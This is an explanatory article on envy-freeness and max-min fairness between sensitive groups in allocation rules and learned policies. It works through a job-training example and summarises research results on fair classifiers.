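# Envy-Freeness and Max-Min Fairness Between Groups in Allocation and Policy Learning

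## What is a group's utility under a policy?

Envy-freeness and max-min fairness are two standards for judging a rule that allocates something valuable, such as training places, loans or medical treatment. A rule is envy-free between groups if no group, going by its own interests, would prefer the treatment another group gets. It is max-min fair if its worst-off group does at least as well as the worst-off group under any other available rule. Economists and philosophers developed both standards for individuals or for positions in society. Statisticians and computer scientists have since applied them to groups such as women and men, often to constrain rules that software learns from data. Applying either standard to groups first requires a number for how well each group fares under a rule.

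Job training is a standard test case. Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the US government paid for courses for low-income adults and young people, and in 1986 the Labor Department commissioned an experiment to measure their effects. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, applicants were randomly assigned to a treatment group, whose members could enrol, or a control group, whose members could not enrol for 18 months. Education Week (1992) reported that, over an 18-month period, adult women in the programme earned $539 more on average than a control group, and adult men $550 more.

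In a small invented example, an employment office has 400 places on a computer course and 1,000 applicants, 800 men and 200 women. A man earns $20,000 in the following year without the course and $23,000 with it. A woman earns $18,000 without it and $20,000 with it. The office worries about unequal treatment of women and men, so these are its *sensitive groups*. Other sensitive groups could be based on age or race. The office's *policy* is the rule that turns what it knows about a person into a decision, or into a probability of getting a place. One policy is to train everyone who earned less than a cutoff last year, with a separate cutoff for each level of education. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) applies rules of this kind to the JTPA records. Another policy is a lottery that gives all 1,000 applicants the same 40 per cent chance. The *outcome* is earnings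 in the following year.

The *group utility* of group s under policy π, or V_s(π) for short, is the average outcome of the group's members when the office follows π. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, build it from two quantities for each person: Y(1), the outcome with a place, and Y(0), the outcome without one. If π(X,S) is the chance that the policy gives a place to somebody with characteristics X in group S, then

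V_s(π) = E[ π(X,S) · Y(1) + (1 − π(X,S)) · Y(0) | S = s ],

where E[… | S = s] stands for the average over the members of group s. Under the lottery men average 0.4 × $23,000 + 0.6 × $20,000 = $21,200, and women average 0.4 × $20,000 + 0.6 × $18,000 = $18,800. Nobody ever observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, so in practice an analyst has to estimate group utilities from records.

The average over everybody is the sum of the group utilities, each multiplied by the group's share of the population, p_s:

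V(π) = Σ_s p_s · V_s(π).

For the lottery, that gives 0.8 × $21,200 + 0.2 × $18,800 = $20,720. Here are the lottery and three other policies the office might follow.

| Policy | Men's average | Women's average | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains | $20,000 | $18,000 | $19,600 |
| Lottery among all applicants | $21,200 | $18,800 | $20,720 |
| All 400 places to men | $21,500 | $18,000 | $20,800 |
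| Every woman first, 200 places left for men | $20,750 | $20,000 | $20,600 |

These numbers depend on when the analyst measures the outcome. The JTPA gains for adults appeared early, but according to GAO's *Job Training Partnership Act*, none of the four groups it compared (adult men, adult women, male youths, female youths) had significantly higher earnings than its control group by the fifth year. A policy that appears to benefit a group at 18 months may have no measurable effect on it at five years.

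*Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2020) measures a group's welfare as its gain over no treatment, W_s(π) = E[ (Y(1) − Y(0)) · π(X,S) | S = s ]. This is V_s(π) minus the group's average outcome with no programme. The amount subtracted is the same under every policy, so an office that only wants the highest overall average reaches the same answer with either measure. However, the two measures can rank the groups differently. When the office trains every woman first, women have the lower income ($20,000 against $20,750) but the larger gain ($2,000 against $750). Women are then worse off if the office cares about how people end up, and men are worse off if it cares about how much it has helped them.

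### Why a small group counts for little

The *utilitarian optimum* is the policy with the highest average outcome over the whole population. In the table, this policy gives all 400 places to men. Viviano and Bradic point out that this objective puts a small weight on the welfare of a minority. This follows from the formula for V(π), in which a $1,000 rise in the men's average adds $800 to the overall average, while the same rise for women adds $200.

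In this example, however, the men get every place because a place raises a man's earnings by $3,000 and a woman's by $2,000. The office would send the places to men even if the groups were equally large. When an office hands out places one at a time and may consider gender, group size doesn't affect its choice, because an extra place moves a small group's average further but that average counts for proportionately less.

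The small weight matters when one decision has to serve both groups. Suppose the office can afford only one course and must fill it by lottery. The computer course adds $3,000 for a man who takes it and $2,000 for a woman, as before, while a vocational course would add $2,000 for a man and $5,000 for a woman. Switching to the vocational course would lower the men's average by $400 and raise the women's by $1,200. With four men to every woman, the overall average would fall by 0.8 × $400 − 0.2 × $1,200 = $80, so the utilitarian office keeps the computer course. In a town with as many women as men, the office would switch, even though the courses' effects on each man and each woman were unchanged.

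Such situations are common because offices are often not allowed to sort people by group. Viviano and Bradic note that designing a separate policy for each group can break discrimination law, which may require the same rule regardless of a person's sensitive attribute. A shared rule forces a compromise between the groups, and under the utilitarian objective the larger group's utility mostly determines that compromise.

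### The Pareto frontier

With two groups, we can draw each policy as a point, with the men's average on the horizontal axis and the women's on the vertical axis. The policies open to the office, including lotteries, fill a four-sided shape. Training nobody gives the bottom left corner, at ($20,000, $18,000). Giving all 400 places to men gives the bottom right, at ($21,500, $18,000). The women-first policy gives the top right, at ($20,750, $20,000). Training every woman and no man, which leaves 200 places empty, gives the top left, at ($20,000, $20,000).

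The *Pareto frontier* is the set of policies under which no group can gain without another group losing. In the picture it is the sloping edge on the right, which runs from the policy that gives all places to men up to the women-first policy and includes the lottery. At any point to the left of this edge, the office leaves places empty and could fill them to make one group better off without making the other worse off.

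Viviano and Bradic trace out the frontier by giving the disadvantaged group a weight α between 0 and 1, giving the other group 1 − α, and finding the policy with the highest weighted sum of the two welfares for every α. The utilitarian optimum is the case where α equals the disadvantaged group's share of the population. For the employment office that share is 0.2, and the best policy is to train only men. This stays the best policy until α passes 3/11, or about 0.27, when it switches to training every woman first. At exactly 3/11, all the points on the edge tie. So weights alone never give a planner a reason to single out the lottery, even though no policy improves on it for both groups.

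The points where women and men have equal incomes form a diagonal line in the same picture. The line touches the office's shape only at the top left corner, where 200 places are empty, so perfect equality is possible in this town but lies off the frontier. Viviano and Bradic give a starker example, in which the number of treatments is limited and unfairness is measured by the gap between the two groups' gains. Treating nobody then counts as perfectly fair, because both gains are zero. To avoid this, they consider only policies on the frontier and choose the fairest of those, an approach that other researchers dispute.

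### Judging decisions and judging what they do

An official checking a policy for discrimination will probably look first at who gets a place. Under the standard that Frauen and colleagues call *action fairness*, decisions do not use group membership and are statistically independent of it, so women and men get places at the same rate. Their other standard, *value fairness*, concerns group utilities and covers both envy-freeness and max-min fairness as they define them. Their examples of decision-makers who may care about value include governments that award scholarships, job training or health insurance. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes a similar shift in research on algorithms, from inequality in decisions towards inequality in their impact on people.

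Under the office's lottery, women and men get places at the same rate, 40 per cent, but the average gain is $1,200 for men and $800 for women, because the course is worth less to women. To give both groups the same average gain while filling every place, the office would have to train about 55 per cent of the women and 36 per cent of the men.

The two standards coincide when a place is worth the same to members of either group, and so is being without one. A group's utility then depends only on the rate at which its members get places, so equal rates mean equal utilities. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that several familiar parity rules require equal expected utility under assumptions like these. An official who checks only the rates is therefore in effect assuming that women and men benefit equally from a place.

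In lending the assumption often looks doubtful. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis et al., 2026) observes that rejecting a qualified applicant can do much more harm to someone from a disadvantaged group, who may have few other places to borrow. So a bank can approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group and still leave the groups with very different benefits. Using a German credit dataset, the paper takes the policies that best trade accuracy against equal approval rates among the creditworthy, and measures them by the lender's profit and the borrowers' utility. Many did worse than policies optimised directly for profit and borrowers' utility.

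There is still a case for looking at decisions. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, imagine an office with two courses, where women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses. The policy with the best outcomes sends every woman to vocational training and every man to computer courses, but a decision-maker who wants equal access to the courses may well object to this segregation. Bearth and colleagues add that the law often forbids discrimination in decisions, and cite the Swiss constitution. They also raise a practical difficulty with outcomes, which depend partly on what people do with an offer. An office controls whom it invites but has much less control over who attends.

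### Where the two criteria came from

*Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson, 2007) traces the idea of envy-freeness to a few pages that the economist Jan Tinbergen wrote in 1953, after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. In 1958 George Gamow and Marvin Stern included a version in a book of puzzles, asking whether three people can share some brandy so that each is content when they disagree about which glass holds the most. Duncan Foley brought the criterion into economics in 1967, requiring that nobody prefer another person's bundle of goods to their own. *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974) called an allocation fair if it was both envy-free and efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

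In Foley's test, each person compares bundles by their own preferences, so nobody has to weigh one person's satisfaction against another's. This feature is easily lost when the test is extended to groups, because comparing the women's average utility with the men's requires a common scale. Earnings in dollars roughly provide one, but a common scale for health or contentment is harder to find.

Max-min fairness goes back to the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only where they most benefit the least advantaged, and it led economists to take seriously a criterion that gives the worst-off absolute priority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice*, economists took longer to notice that Rawls meant the principle to apply to primary goods rather than utilities. Primary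 goods are things people want whatever their plans in life, such as income, rights and opportunities.

Viviano and Bradic defined envy-freeness for treatment rules in 2020, and in 2023 Frauen and colleagues adapted both envy-freeness and max-min fairness from the literature on resource allocation. Their versions compare averages over sensitive groups, whereas Foley compared individuals and Rawls compared social positions. This is a considerable change, because Rawls's least advantaged are the people with the fewest primary goods, while women or men as a group include people with a great many and people with hardly any.

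### People inside the average

Frauen and colleagues give a toy example about student loans in which a group's average describes its members badly. The outcome is a change in salary, scored +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. The bank lends to every student with high grades, regardless of gender. Women with low grades get no loan and score +1, while women with high grades get a loan and score −1. The two groups of women are the same size, so the average for women is zero, although no woman scores zero.

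The same thing can happen in the employment office's town. Suppose that without training, half the men earn $10,000 and the other half earn $30,000, which gives the men's average of $20,000, while every woman earns $18,000. Women are the worse-off group, so an office that follows max-min fairness between groups will give them priority, even though the poorest applicants are all men.

The choice of groups also determines which differences an analyst can see. When adults in the JTPA experiment are grouped by gender, their gains are almost identical, at $539 and $550. A difference appears when participants are grouped by age, since GAO found significant gains in some early years for adults and none for youths. According to Education Week (1994), young people who had left school made up 23 per cent of participants in the relevant part of the programme. A policy could pass any test of fairness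 between women and men while failing most of these young people.

A small change in an average can hide considerable gains and losses. When Bearth and colleagues used Swiss administrative records to make the assignment of unemployed people to programmes independent of sensitive attributes, average employment chances fell only slightly. Yet some types of unemployed people gained and others lost, mostly among those with weak ties to the labour market.

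An analyst can split the groups more finely, by gender, age and prior earnings together, but then has fewer records from which to estimate each group's utility. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* drops groups from the objective and instead penalises the spread of incomes across individuals, because a policy that maximises average income may widen the gaps between people. This takes account of the poor men in the example above, but it treats a gap between two men the same as an equally wide gap between a man and a woman. An office with a duty not to discriminate by gender needs to distinguish the two.

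## What does it mean for one group to envy another?

A single inequality expresses Foley's test for individuals. Suppose a set of goods has to be shared out. Write A_i for the share that person i receives, and u_i for the value that person i puts on any share. The division is envy-free if

u_i(A_i) ≥ u_i(A_j) for every pair of people i and j.

Ebadian, Freeman and Shah point out in *Harm Ratio* that anyone with a complaint can name another person whose share they would rather have. Both sides of the envy-freeness inequality use the same person's utility function, u_i, so the test doesn't need a common scale for comparing utilities between people.

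At the employment office, every applicant gains from the computer course, so anyone with a lower chance of a place than somebody else envies that person. Only rules that give all 1,000 applicants the same chance, such as the lottery, pass the test. Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2019), in *Envy-Free Classification*, reach the same conclusion about lending and predicting reoffending, and say that individual envy-freeness does not suit problems with one good and one bad outcome. They apply it where there are many outcomes and tastes differ, as with credit card advertisements. Bob may see a card with a worse interest rate than Alice's and still not envy her, if his card suits him better.

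Balcan and colleagues then studied *classifiers*, rules that sort people into categories (here, by which advertisement they should see). They asked whether, if nobody in a sample envies anybody else under a classifier, the same will be nearly true of people outside the sample. If the classifier can take any form, the sample may have to grow exponentially with the number of characteristics on which people differ. If it is a random mixture of simple classifiers, a far smaller sample is enough, and its size grows almost in proportion to a standard measure of the simple classifiers' complexity.

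Once the test compares group averages, it is no longer obvious what it means for women to be treated as men are. They could be judged by the men's rule, given the men's places, or given the men's qualifications and judged by the men's rule. Each choice gives a different test.

Two policies for the office illustrate the differences. Under the *men-only lottery*, the office gives its 400 places to a randomly chosen half of the men and turns every woman away. Under the *certificate rule*, it trains everyone who holds a certain technical certificate, which half of the men in this town have and none of the women do. Assume for now that the certificate affects neither earnings nor the value of the course. Men then average $21,500 and women $18,000 under both policies.

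### Under the other group's rule

Write π_s for the rule that the office applies to group s. No group envies another group's rule if

V_s(π_s) ≥ V_s(π_s′) for every pair of groups s and s′.

The left side is the group's utility under its own rule, and the right side is the utility the same people, with the same characteristics, would have if the office judged them by the other group's rule. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) calls this condition *preferred treatment*. It measures a group's utility by the share of its members who receive the good decision, such as a loan.

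In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) make the same comparison with medicine in mind. Patients want a correct diagnosis rather than a particular one, so a group's preference depends on accuracy. If R_s(h) is the error rate of classifier h among members of group s, envy-freeness requires R_s(h_s) ≤ R_s(h_s′). They also require *rationality*, R_s(h_s) ≤ R_s(h_0), where h_0 is a single classifier that ignores group membership. If both conditions hold, a group has no collective reason to hide or misstate its sensitive attribute.

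Misreporting is also the idea behind the incentive-compatibility measure of Viviano and Bradic:

I_s(π) = E[ (Y(1) − Y(0)) · (π(X,s′) − π(X,s)) | S = s ].

This is what the members of group s would gain on average by claiming to belong to the other group. Under the men-only lottery, women who passed as men would have a 50 per cent chance of a place worth $2,000, so I_s is $1,000 for women. (Training them would take 100 places that the office does not have. The measure ignores this.)

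Under the certificate rule, I_s is zero for both groups. The office applies the same rule to women and men, so π_s and π_s′ are the same function and the two sides of every comparison are equal. Zafar and colleagues note that a classifier that does not use group membership always satisfies preferred treatment. They regard this as an advantage because it makes their condition a relaxation of *treatment parity*, the requirement that decisions ignore the sensitive attribute. In theory, the most accurate classifier with preferred treatment is therefore at least as accurate as the best one with treatment parity. But because every rule that ignores group membership passes, the test cannot detect one that shuts women out by requiring a certificate.

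A decision-maker can also evade the test by using separate rules for each group, according to Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah (2020) in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*. Suppose everyone wants a loan, and a bank rejects everyone in group G. For the other group, the bank uses a rule that accepts everyone except people whose characteristics reveal them to be members of G. The members of G would gain nothing from the other group's rule, so there is no envy, even if both groups deserve the loans equally. Hossain and colleagues add that an auditor needs the rules to run the test, and decision-makers often keep them private.

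### With the other group's places

Hossain and colleagues therefore compare decisions rather than rules. If h(x) is the decision for person x, group s does not envy group s′ by more than ε when

E[ u(x, h(x̂)) − u(x, h(x)) | x in s, x̂ in s′ ] ≤ ε.

The average is over all pairs made up of one person from each group. In the office, each woman compares what her own treatment is worth to her with what a randomly chosen man's would be worth to her. Half of the men get places under the certificate rule, so a random man's treatment is worth $1,000 to her on average and her own is worth nothing. By this measure, the certificate rule fails by the same amount as the men-only lottery.

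Hossain and colleagues prove that when everybody values the good decision at 1 and the bad one at 0, neither group envies the other exactly when both receive good decisions at equal rates. This is *statistical parity*, which action fairness also requires. If the comparison covers only people who merit the good decision, such as borrowers who would repay, the absence of envy is instead the same as *equal opportunity*. The choice between these versions matters a great deal in lending. If a smaller share of women than men can repay, and a bank approves only people who can, women envy men in the first version but not in the second.

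The test also does not measure how well a rule selects people. Suppose the office gave places to 40 per cent of each group, choosing the men who would gain most but drawing the women by lot. A woman who received a random man's treatment would still have a 40 per cent chance of a place, so this test would show no envy. Yet women would do better if the office chose them the way it chooses men, and comparing the rules would show this.

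In fair division, the term "group envy-freeness" has an older and much stronger meaning. In the version that Ebadian and colleagues attribute to Berliant and co-authors (1992), an allocation is group envy-free if no set of people could take the goods of another set of the same size and divide them among themselves so that at least one of them is better off and none is worse off. The condition covers every set of people, including single individuals, so it implies individual envy-freeness. The versions for women and men are weaker than individual envy-freeness, because one woman's satisfaction can make up for another's envy.

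### With the other group's characteristics as well

Under the certificate rule, women might object that they would have held certificates too if they had grown up as men in this town. Viviano and Bradic's *counterfactual envy* measures that complaint. Write X(s) for the characteristics a person would have as a member of group s, and V_{π(x,m)}(x,w) for the average outcome of women with characteristics x under the men's rule. Women's envy of men is

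𝒜(m,w;π) = E[ V_{π(X(m),m)}(X(m),w) ] − E[ V_{π(X(w),w)}(X(w),w) ].

The first term is what women would earn on average if they had the men's mix of characteristics and faced the men's rule, but still responded to the course as women do. The second term is what women actually earn on average. If women held certificates at the same rate as men, half of them would get a place, and their average earnings would be $19,000 instead of $18,000. Their envy is therefore $1,000, even though the office applies the same rule to everybody.

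The measure can also include inequality that the office did not create. Suppose a certificate did raise earnings, by $4,000. Women would then earn $2,000 more on average with the men's certificates, even if the office trained nobody, and the formula would count that as envy. This part of the measure is the same under every policy, so it does not change which policy leaves women with the least envy, but it makes the total a poor guide to how much envy the office has caused.

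To estimate counterfactual envy from records, an analyst has to assume that the sensitive attribute is *unconfounded*. Roughly, this means that nothing that helps determine a person's group also affects their characteristics or outcomes by another route. The analyst can then use men's characteristics and outcomes to estimate what women's characteristics would have been as men, and how much of the difference comes from gender itself. Viviano and Bradic consider the assumption reasonable for gender and age, which have no causes among the things a policymaker measures. They are more doubtful about race, because a person's race depends on their parents, whose circumstances also affect the person's income. A comparison of Black and white applicants would then mix the effects of race and family wealth. They suggest comparing people whose parents had similar characteristics, which requires records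 of the parents.

The assumption may also fail for gender if the records cover only people who applied. If women apply for a computer course only when they are unusually determined, while men apply routinely, then female and male applicants differ in determination as well as gender, even though gender was unconfounded at birth.

A separate problem arises when a planner wants to protect both groups. In the 2021 version of their paper, Viviano and Bradic add the two envy terms together:

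E(π) = 𝒜(m,w;π) + 𝒜(w,m;π).

A term is negative when a group prefers its own treatment, so it can cancel the other group's envy. In the office, if the certificate again affects neither earnings nor gains, women's envy under the certificate rule is +$1,000. Men's is −$1,500, because with the women's characteristics they would lose a 50 per cent chance of a place worth $3,000. The sum is −$500. Under the lottery for all applicants both terms are zero, so a planner who minimises the sum would prefer to train only men. The policy that trains every woman first has the highest sum, +$750.

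This follows from how the sum is calculated. If r_m and r_w are the shares of men and women who get places, and these shares do not depend on certificates, women's envy is $2,000 × (r_m − r_w) and men's is $3,000 × (r_w − r_m). The sum is −$1,000 × (r_m − r_w), which falls as men get more of the places. Minimising it therefore favours the group that benefits more from the course, much as maximising average earnings does. Viviano and Bradic consider only policies on the Pareto frontier, but this does not solve the problem, because all of the policies just compared lie on it. Their incentive-compatibility measure has the same weakness because its two terms are added in the same way. It also comes to −$500 under the men-only lottery.

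Hossain and colleagues avoid the problem in their own measure by counting negative envy as zero. Making the same change to E(π) gives the lottery a score of $0, the certificate rule $1,000 and the women-first policy $2,250, so the lottery ranks as the fairest. The change should add little computation, because minimising the positive part of each term takes one extra variable and two linear inequalities per group, which fit into the kind of optimisation problem that Viviano and Bradic already solve.

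### Equal utility is a different requirement

Frauen and colleagues use the name "envy-free fairness" for another condition:

|V_s(π) − V_s′(π)| ≤ α for every pair of groups.

The decision-maker chooses α, the maximum allowed difference between the groups' average outcomes. This condition compares the women's average with the men's, so it needs a common scale, and it does not consider how women would evaluate the men's treatment. An envy test compares women's outcomes only with other outcomes for women.

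Hossain and colleagues use a small example to show that neither envy-freeness nor equal utility implies the other. One person values outcome A at 1 and outcome B at 0, and a second person values A at 0 and B at 1. If both receive B, neither envies the other, because they have the same outcome, but their utilities are 0 and 1. If each person instead receives the outcome they value at 0, their utilities are equal, but each would rather have what the other has.

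Researchers in fair division call the equal-utility condition *equitability*. Hossain and colleagues call the group version *group equitability*, and they note that Ben-Porat and co-authors proposed the same condition at about the same time as *welfare-equalizing fairness*. *Equal-utility constraint* is a plainer name for the condition that Frauen and colleagues use, and it reserves "envy" for tests in which a group uses its own utility to value another group's treatment.

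The four policies for the office show how much the results of the tests can differ. The envy figures are for whichever group envies more, and the last column is the smallest α for which the policy satisfies the equal-utility constraint.

| Policy | Envy of the other group's rule | Envy of its places | Counterfactual envy | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all applicants | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,400 |
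| Men-only lottery | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| Certificate rule | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| Every woman first | $2,250 | $2,250 | $2,250 | $750 |

The women-first policy comes closest to equal utility but produces the most envy. An official who set α at $1,000 would reject the lottery, under which nobody envies anyone, and accept the women-first policy, under which men envy women. This happens because women start out $2,000 behind. The equal-utility constraint requires the office to make up for that, while the first two envy tests depend only on what the office hands out.

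Some recent work still conflates the two. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) defines a general form of group fairness by the similarity between the average utilities of people with and without a protected attribute. It then argues that group fairness rules out envy between people who differ only in that attribute. This does not follow if the averages are taken over whole groups. Even if the office trained enough women to equalise the two groups' average gains, a man without a place would still envy an otherwise identical woman who has one.

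### What happened when researchers trained classifiers this way

Zafar and colleagues ran the first experiments on preferred treatment. In one, they generated 20,000 artificial cases, each with two characteristics and a correct label, positive or negative. Each case belonged to one of two groups, depending on those characteristics. They trained several versions of logistic regression, a standard method that separates two classes with a straight line. They used 70 per cent of the cases for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this over five random splits. A group's benefit was the share of its members whom the classifier labelled positive.

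With a separate classifier for each group and no fairness condition, accuracy was 87 per cent, and the two groups' benefits were 16 and 85 per cent. The worse-off group envied the other slightly, since the other group's classifier would have given it 20 per cent. A single classifier that had to give both groups the same benefit was only 57 per cent accurate. The classifiers with preferred treatment were still 87 per cent accurate, and each group preferred its own classifier, but the benefits were 20 and 84 per cent, so the gap between the groups was nearly as wide as with no fairness condition.

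Zafar and colleagues also tried a standard called *preferred impact*, which requires each group to do at least as well as it would under the equal-benefit classifier. This gave 76 per cent accuracy. One group had a benefit rate of 86 per cent but would have had 96 per cent under the other group's classifier, so a policy can improve on parity for both groups and still leave one envious.

Zafar and colleagues repeated the comparison on three real datasets, covering criminal defendants, census incomes and police stops in New York. Without a fairness condition, at least one group always preferred the other group's classifier. Preferred treatment removed this envy without visibly reducing accuracy. Requiring both preferred treatment and preferred impact was harder, and on the income data it gave slightly lower accuracy than parity did. They suspect that splitting the data by group left too few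 cases to train on.

Ustun and colleagues examined that difficulty two years later. On the training data, the most accurate classifier for each group satisfies rationality and envy-freeness automatically, because no other classifier of the same type makes fewer mistakes on that group. The trouble comes with new people. They prove that both guarantees hold, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every group s has at least

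n_s = (64 ln|H| + 4 ln(2|Z|²/δ)) / ε_s²

cases. Here |H| is the number of classifiers to choose from, |Z| is the number of groups, and ε_s, which must be positive, is the smallest margin by which the group's own classifier beats the alternatives on the training data. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed, which makes the guarantee hardest to give to small groups.

Ustun and colleagues responded with a procedure that trains separate classifiers only for the attributes where the data support doing so. They tested it on five datasets, each with between 4 and 12 groups. The income data, for example, had 12 groups defined by gender, immigrant status and marital status. They counted a violation when the pooled classifier or another group's classifier made significantly fewer errors on a group's new cases than the group's own classifier did. Across the five datasets, Zafar and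 colleagues' method, trained on all the attributes at once, produced seven violations, and the new procedure produced none. Ustun and colleagues trace some of the older method's failures to an approximation it uses in training, which can produce envy even on the training data. The new procedure's result is weaker than it sounds, because they assumed there was no envy unless a statistical test showed otherwise, and such a test will miss a good deal of envy in small groups.

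Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, keep the same two guarantees but drop the sensitive groups, so their program never uses race, sex or age as an input. It learns how to divide people into groups and trains a classifier for each group at the same time, seeking the division in which people do best with their own group's classifier. They score the result by counting the people in the test data for whom the assigned classifier does no worse than the pooled classifier or any other group's.

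On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, 90.6 per cent met this standard with the learned groups, against 78.9 per cent with a division by sex. Accuracy was 74.2 per cent with the learned groups, 65.9 per cent with the division by sex and 70.7 per cent with a single pooled classifier. Dividing people by the sensitive attribute was also less accurate than pooling on the income, violent-crime and bank-marketing data, so separate classifiers for women and men, or for racial groups, can easily fail the rationality guarantee. On the income data, though, dividing by race did slightly better than the learned groups on the main measure, 91.6 per cent against 90.7. Cai and colleagues also chose their program's settings for each dataset by that measure, which may explain part of the program's lead.

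Their guarantee, though, applies to groups that the program creates. The program can divide people so that no group prefers another group's classifier, even if women as a whole would be better off with a different one. That may be acceptable in speech recognition, where the aim is accuracy for everybody, but the guarantee doesn't help an office that has to show it treats women and men fairly.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) keeps known groups and gives each its own model. It also keeps the condition that no group may have lower accuracy than under a classifier trained on everyone. But it replaces envy-freeness with the goal of narrowing the accuracy gap between groups, which is closer to an equal-utility constraint with a minimum for each group.

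## What does max-min fairness require?

The equal-utility constraint limits the gap between groups, so an office can satisfy it by holding the better-off group down. Max-min fairness ignores the gap and looks only at the lowest group utility. A policy π* is max-min fair if

π* ∈ argmax_π min_s V_s(π).

Max-min fairness requires the office to find the lowest group average outcome for each policy it could follow, then pick the policy where that lowest average is highest. At the employment office, the lowest average is $18,000 if nobody trains or if men get every place, $18,800 under the lottery for all applicants, and $20,000 if every woman gets a place before any man. The women-first policy is max-min fair because no policy can raise women's average above $20,000, which is what a woman with a place earns.

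Max-min fairness sometimes requires a lottery. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between two actions. One is worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, and the other is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Either action alone leaves one group with nothing, while choosing between them by coin toss gives each group ½ on average. If a third action is worth ⅔ to both groups, max-min fairness requires choosing it, although each group would get more from one of the other two.

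An official can check the equal-utility constraint by comparing the groups' average outcomes. Checking max-min fairness also requires a comparison with the alternatives, as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) point out in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* If women average $18,800, an official can't tell from that average alone whether the office could have done better for them.

The available policies also determine whether max-min fairness changes which policy is chosen. Frauen and colleagues prove that if every policy is available, including those that use group membership, some policy with the highest overall average is also max-min fair. Such a policy treats everyone who gains and nobody who loses, which gives each group its highest possible average. They conclude that max-min fairness is useful only in combination with action fairness. That holds in their setting, where treatment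 is unlimited, but the office has only 400 places, so its groups compete even if it may use gender to assign places.

### Breaking ties with leximin

Training every woman and leaving the other 200 places empty gives the same lowest group average, $20,000, as the women-first policy, so max-min fairness permits leaving those places unused.

The problem can be much worse with three groups. For example, the third group might be 100 recent immigrants who do not speak the language of the course and earn $15,000 with or without it.

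| Policy | Immigrants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains | $15,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| Lottery among women and men | $15,000 | $18,800 | $21,200 |
| Every woman, no man | $15,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Every woman first, then 200 men | $15,000 | $20,000 | $20,750 |

All policies have the same lowest average, $15,000, so all are max-min fair, including one that trains no one. *Leximin* breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest averages, which leaves the two policies that train every woman, and then the third-lowest, which leaves only the women-first policy.

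Leximin always rules out this kind of waste. Suppose the office could raise one group's average without lowering any other's. If each policy's averages are listed from lowest to highest, the improved policy's list is at least as high at every position and higher in at least one, so leximin prefers it. A leximin policy therefore lies on the Pareto frontier.

Hertweck and colleagues repeat an example in which ten people share 40 units of food or medicine and each needs five to live. If the outcome is the number of units a person receives, max-min requires giving everyone four units, and all ten die. If the outcome is survival, max-min rates saving eight people no better than letting everyone die, because somebody dies either way. Leximin applied to survival requires saving eight people.

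### How far the group version departs from Rawls

Rawls's difference principle applies more narrowly than the formula suggests. It concerns economic inequalities of income, wealth, powers and prerogatives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, and it compares whole economic systems. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) offered his principles for the "basic structure" of society, its main institutions, and a training programme is one small part of that structure.

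Rawls also ranks the difference principle last. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) stresses that equal basic liberties come first and equality of opportunity second. A follower of Rawls would therefore have to ask whether reserving places for women is compatible with fair competition for positions before asking how much it helps the worst-off.

Rawls's own text offers some support for applying his principle to sensitive groups. Hertweck and colleagues note that he illustrates it with the average expectations of social classes and with a "representative man" who is worst off. Later philosophers replaced these classes with individuals. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) argues from Rawls's idea of efficiency and his idea that an inequality is fair if reducing it would hurt others or fail to help the worst-off. A classifier that gives every group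 the same utility trivially satisfies the second idea, since no inequality remains, but it can be inefficient.

This is a good argument for preferring max-min to equality, but it does not show that women and men, two groups that each include rich and poor people, are the right positions to compare.

The case against applying max-min fairness to groups starts from the reason for protecting the worst-off. Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* discusses the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö's view that a gain to one person cannot compensate another for a loss, so the principle should apply to individuals. A group average permits this kind of compensation. For example, an office could raise the women's average by helping women who already earn well while poorer women lose. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes the group version as Rawlsian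 between groups and utilitarian within them.

Hertweck and colleagues would use a theory of justice to set the ideal for individuals. Since no real system reaches that ideal, they would use group statistics to check whether the shortfalls fall more heavily on some groups. An employment office would target the poorest applicants, whoever they are, and then check whether women miss out more often than men. This would take account of the low-earning men hidden by the men's average, provided the office knows each applicant's circumstances.

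### Worst off by which measure?

After an office has chosen its groups, it still has to decide what "worst off" means. Suppose two groups of equal size compete for training, and there are places for half of the people. The outcome is the chance of having a steady job a year later. Group A's chance is 0.2 without training, and training raises it by 0.5. Group B's chance is 0.6 without training, and training raises it by 0.1.

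If a share a of group A gets places, there is room for a share 1 − a of group B. The final levels are

V_A = 0.2 + 0.5a and V_B = 0.6 + 0.1(1 − a).

V_A rises with a and V_B falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they meet. That happens at a = 5/6, when both groups have a chance of about 0.62. If the office instead applies max-min to gains, it equalises 0.5a and 0.1(1 − a), which gives a = 1/6. Group A, which started far behind, then gets one sixth of the places and ends at 0.28, while B ends at 0.68.

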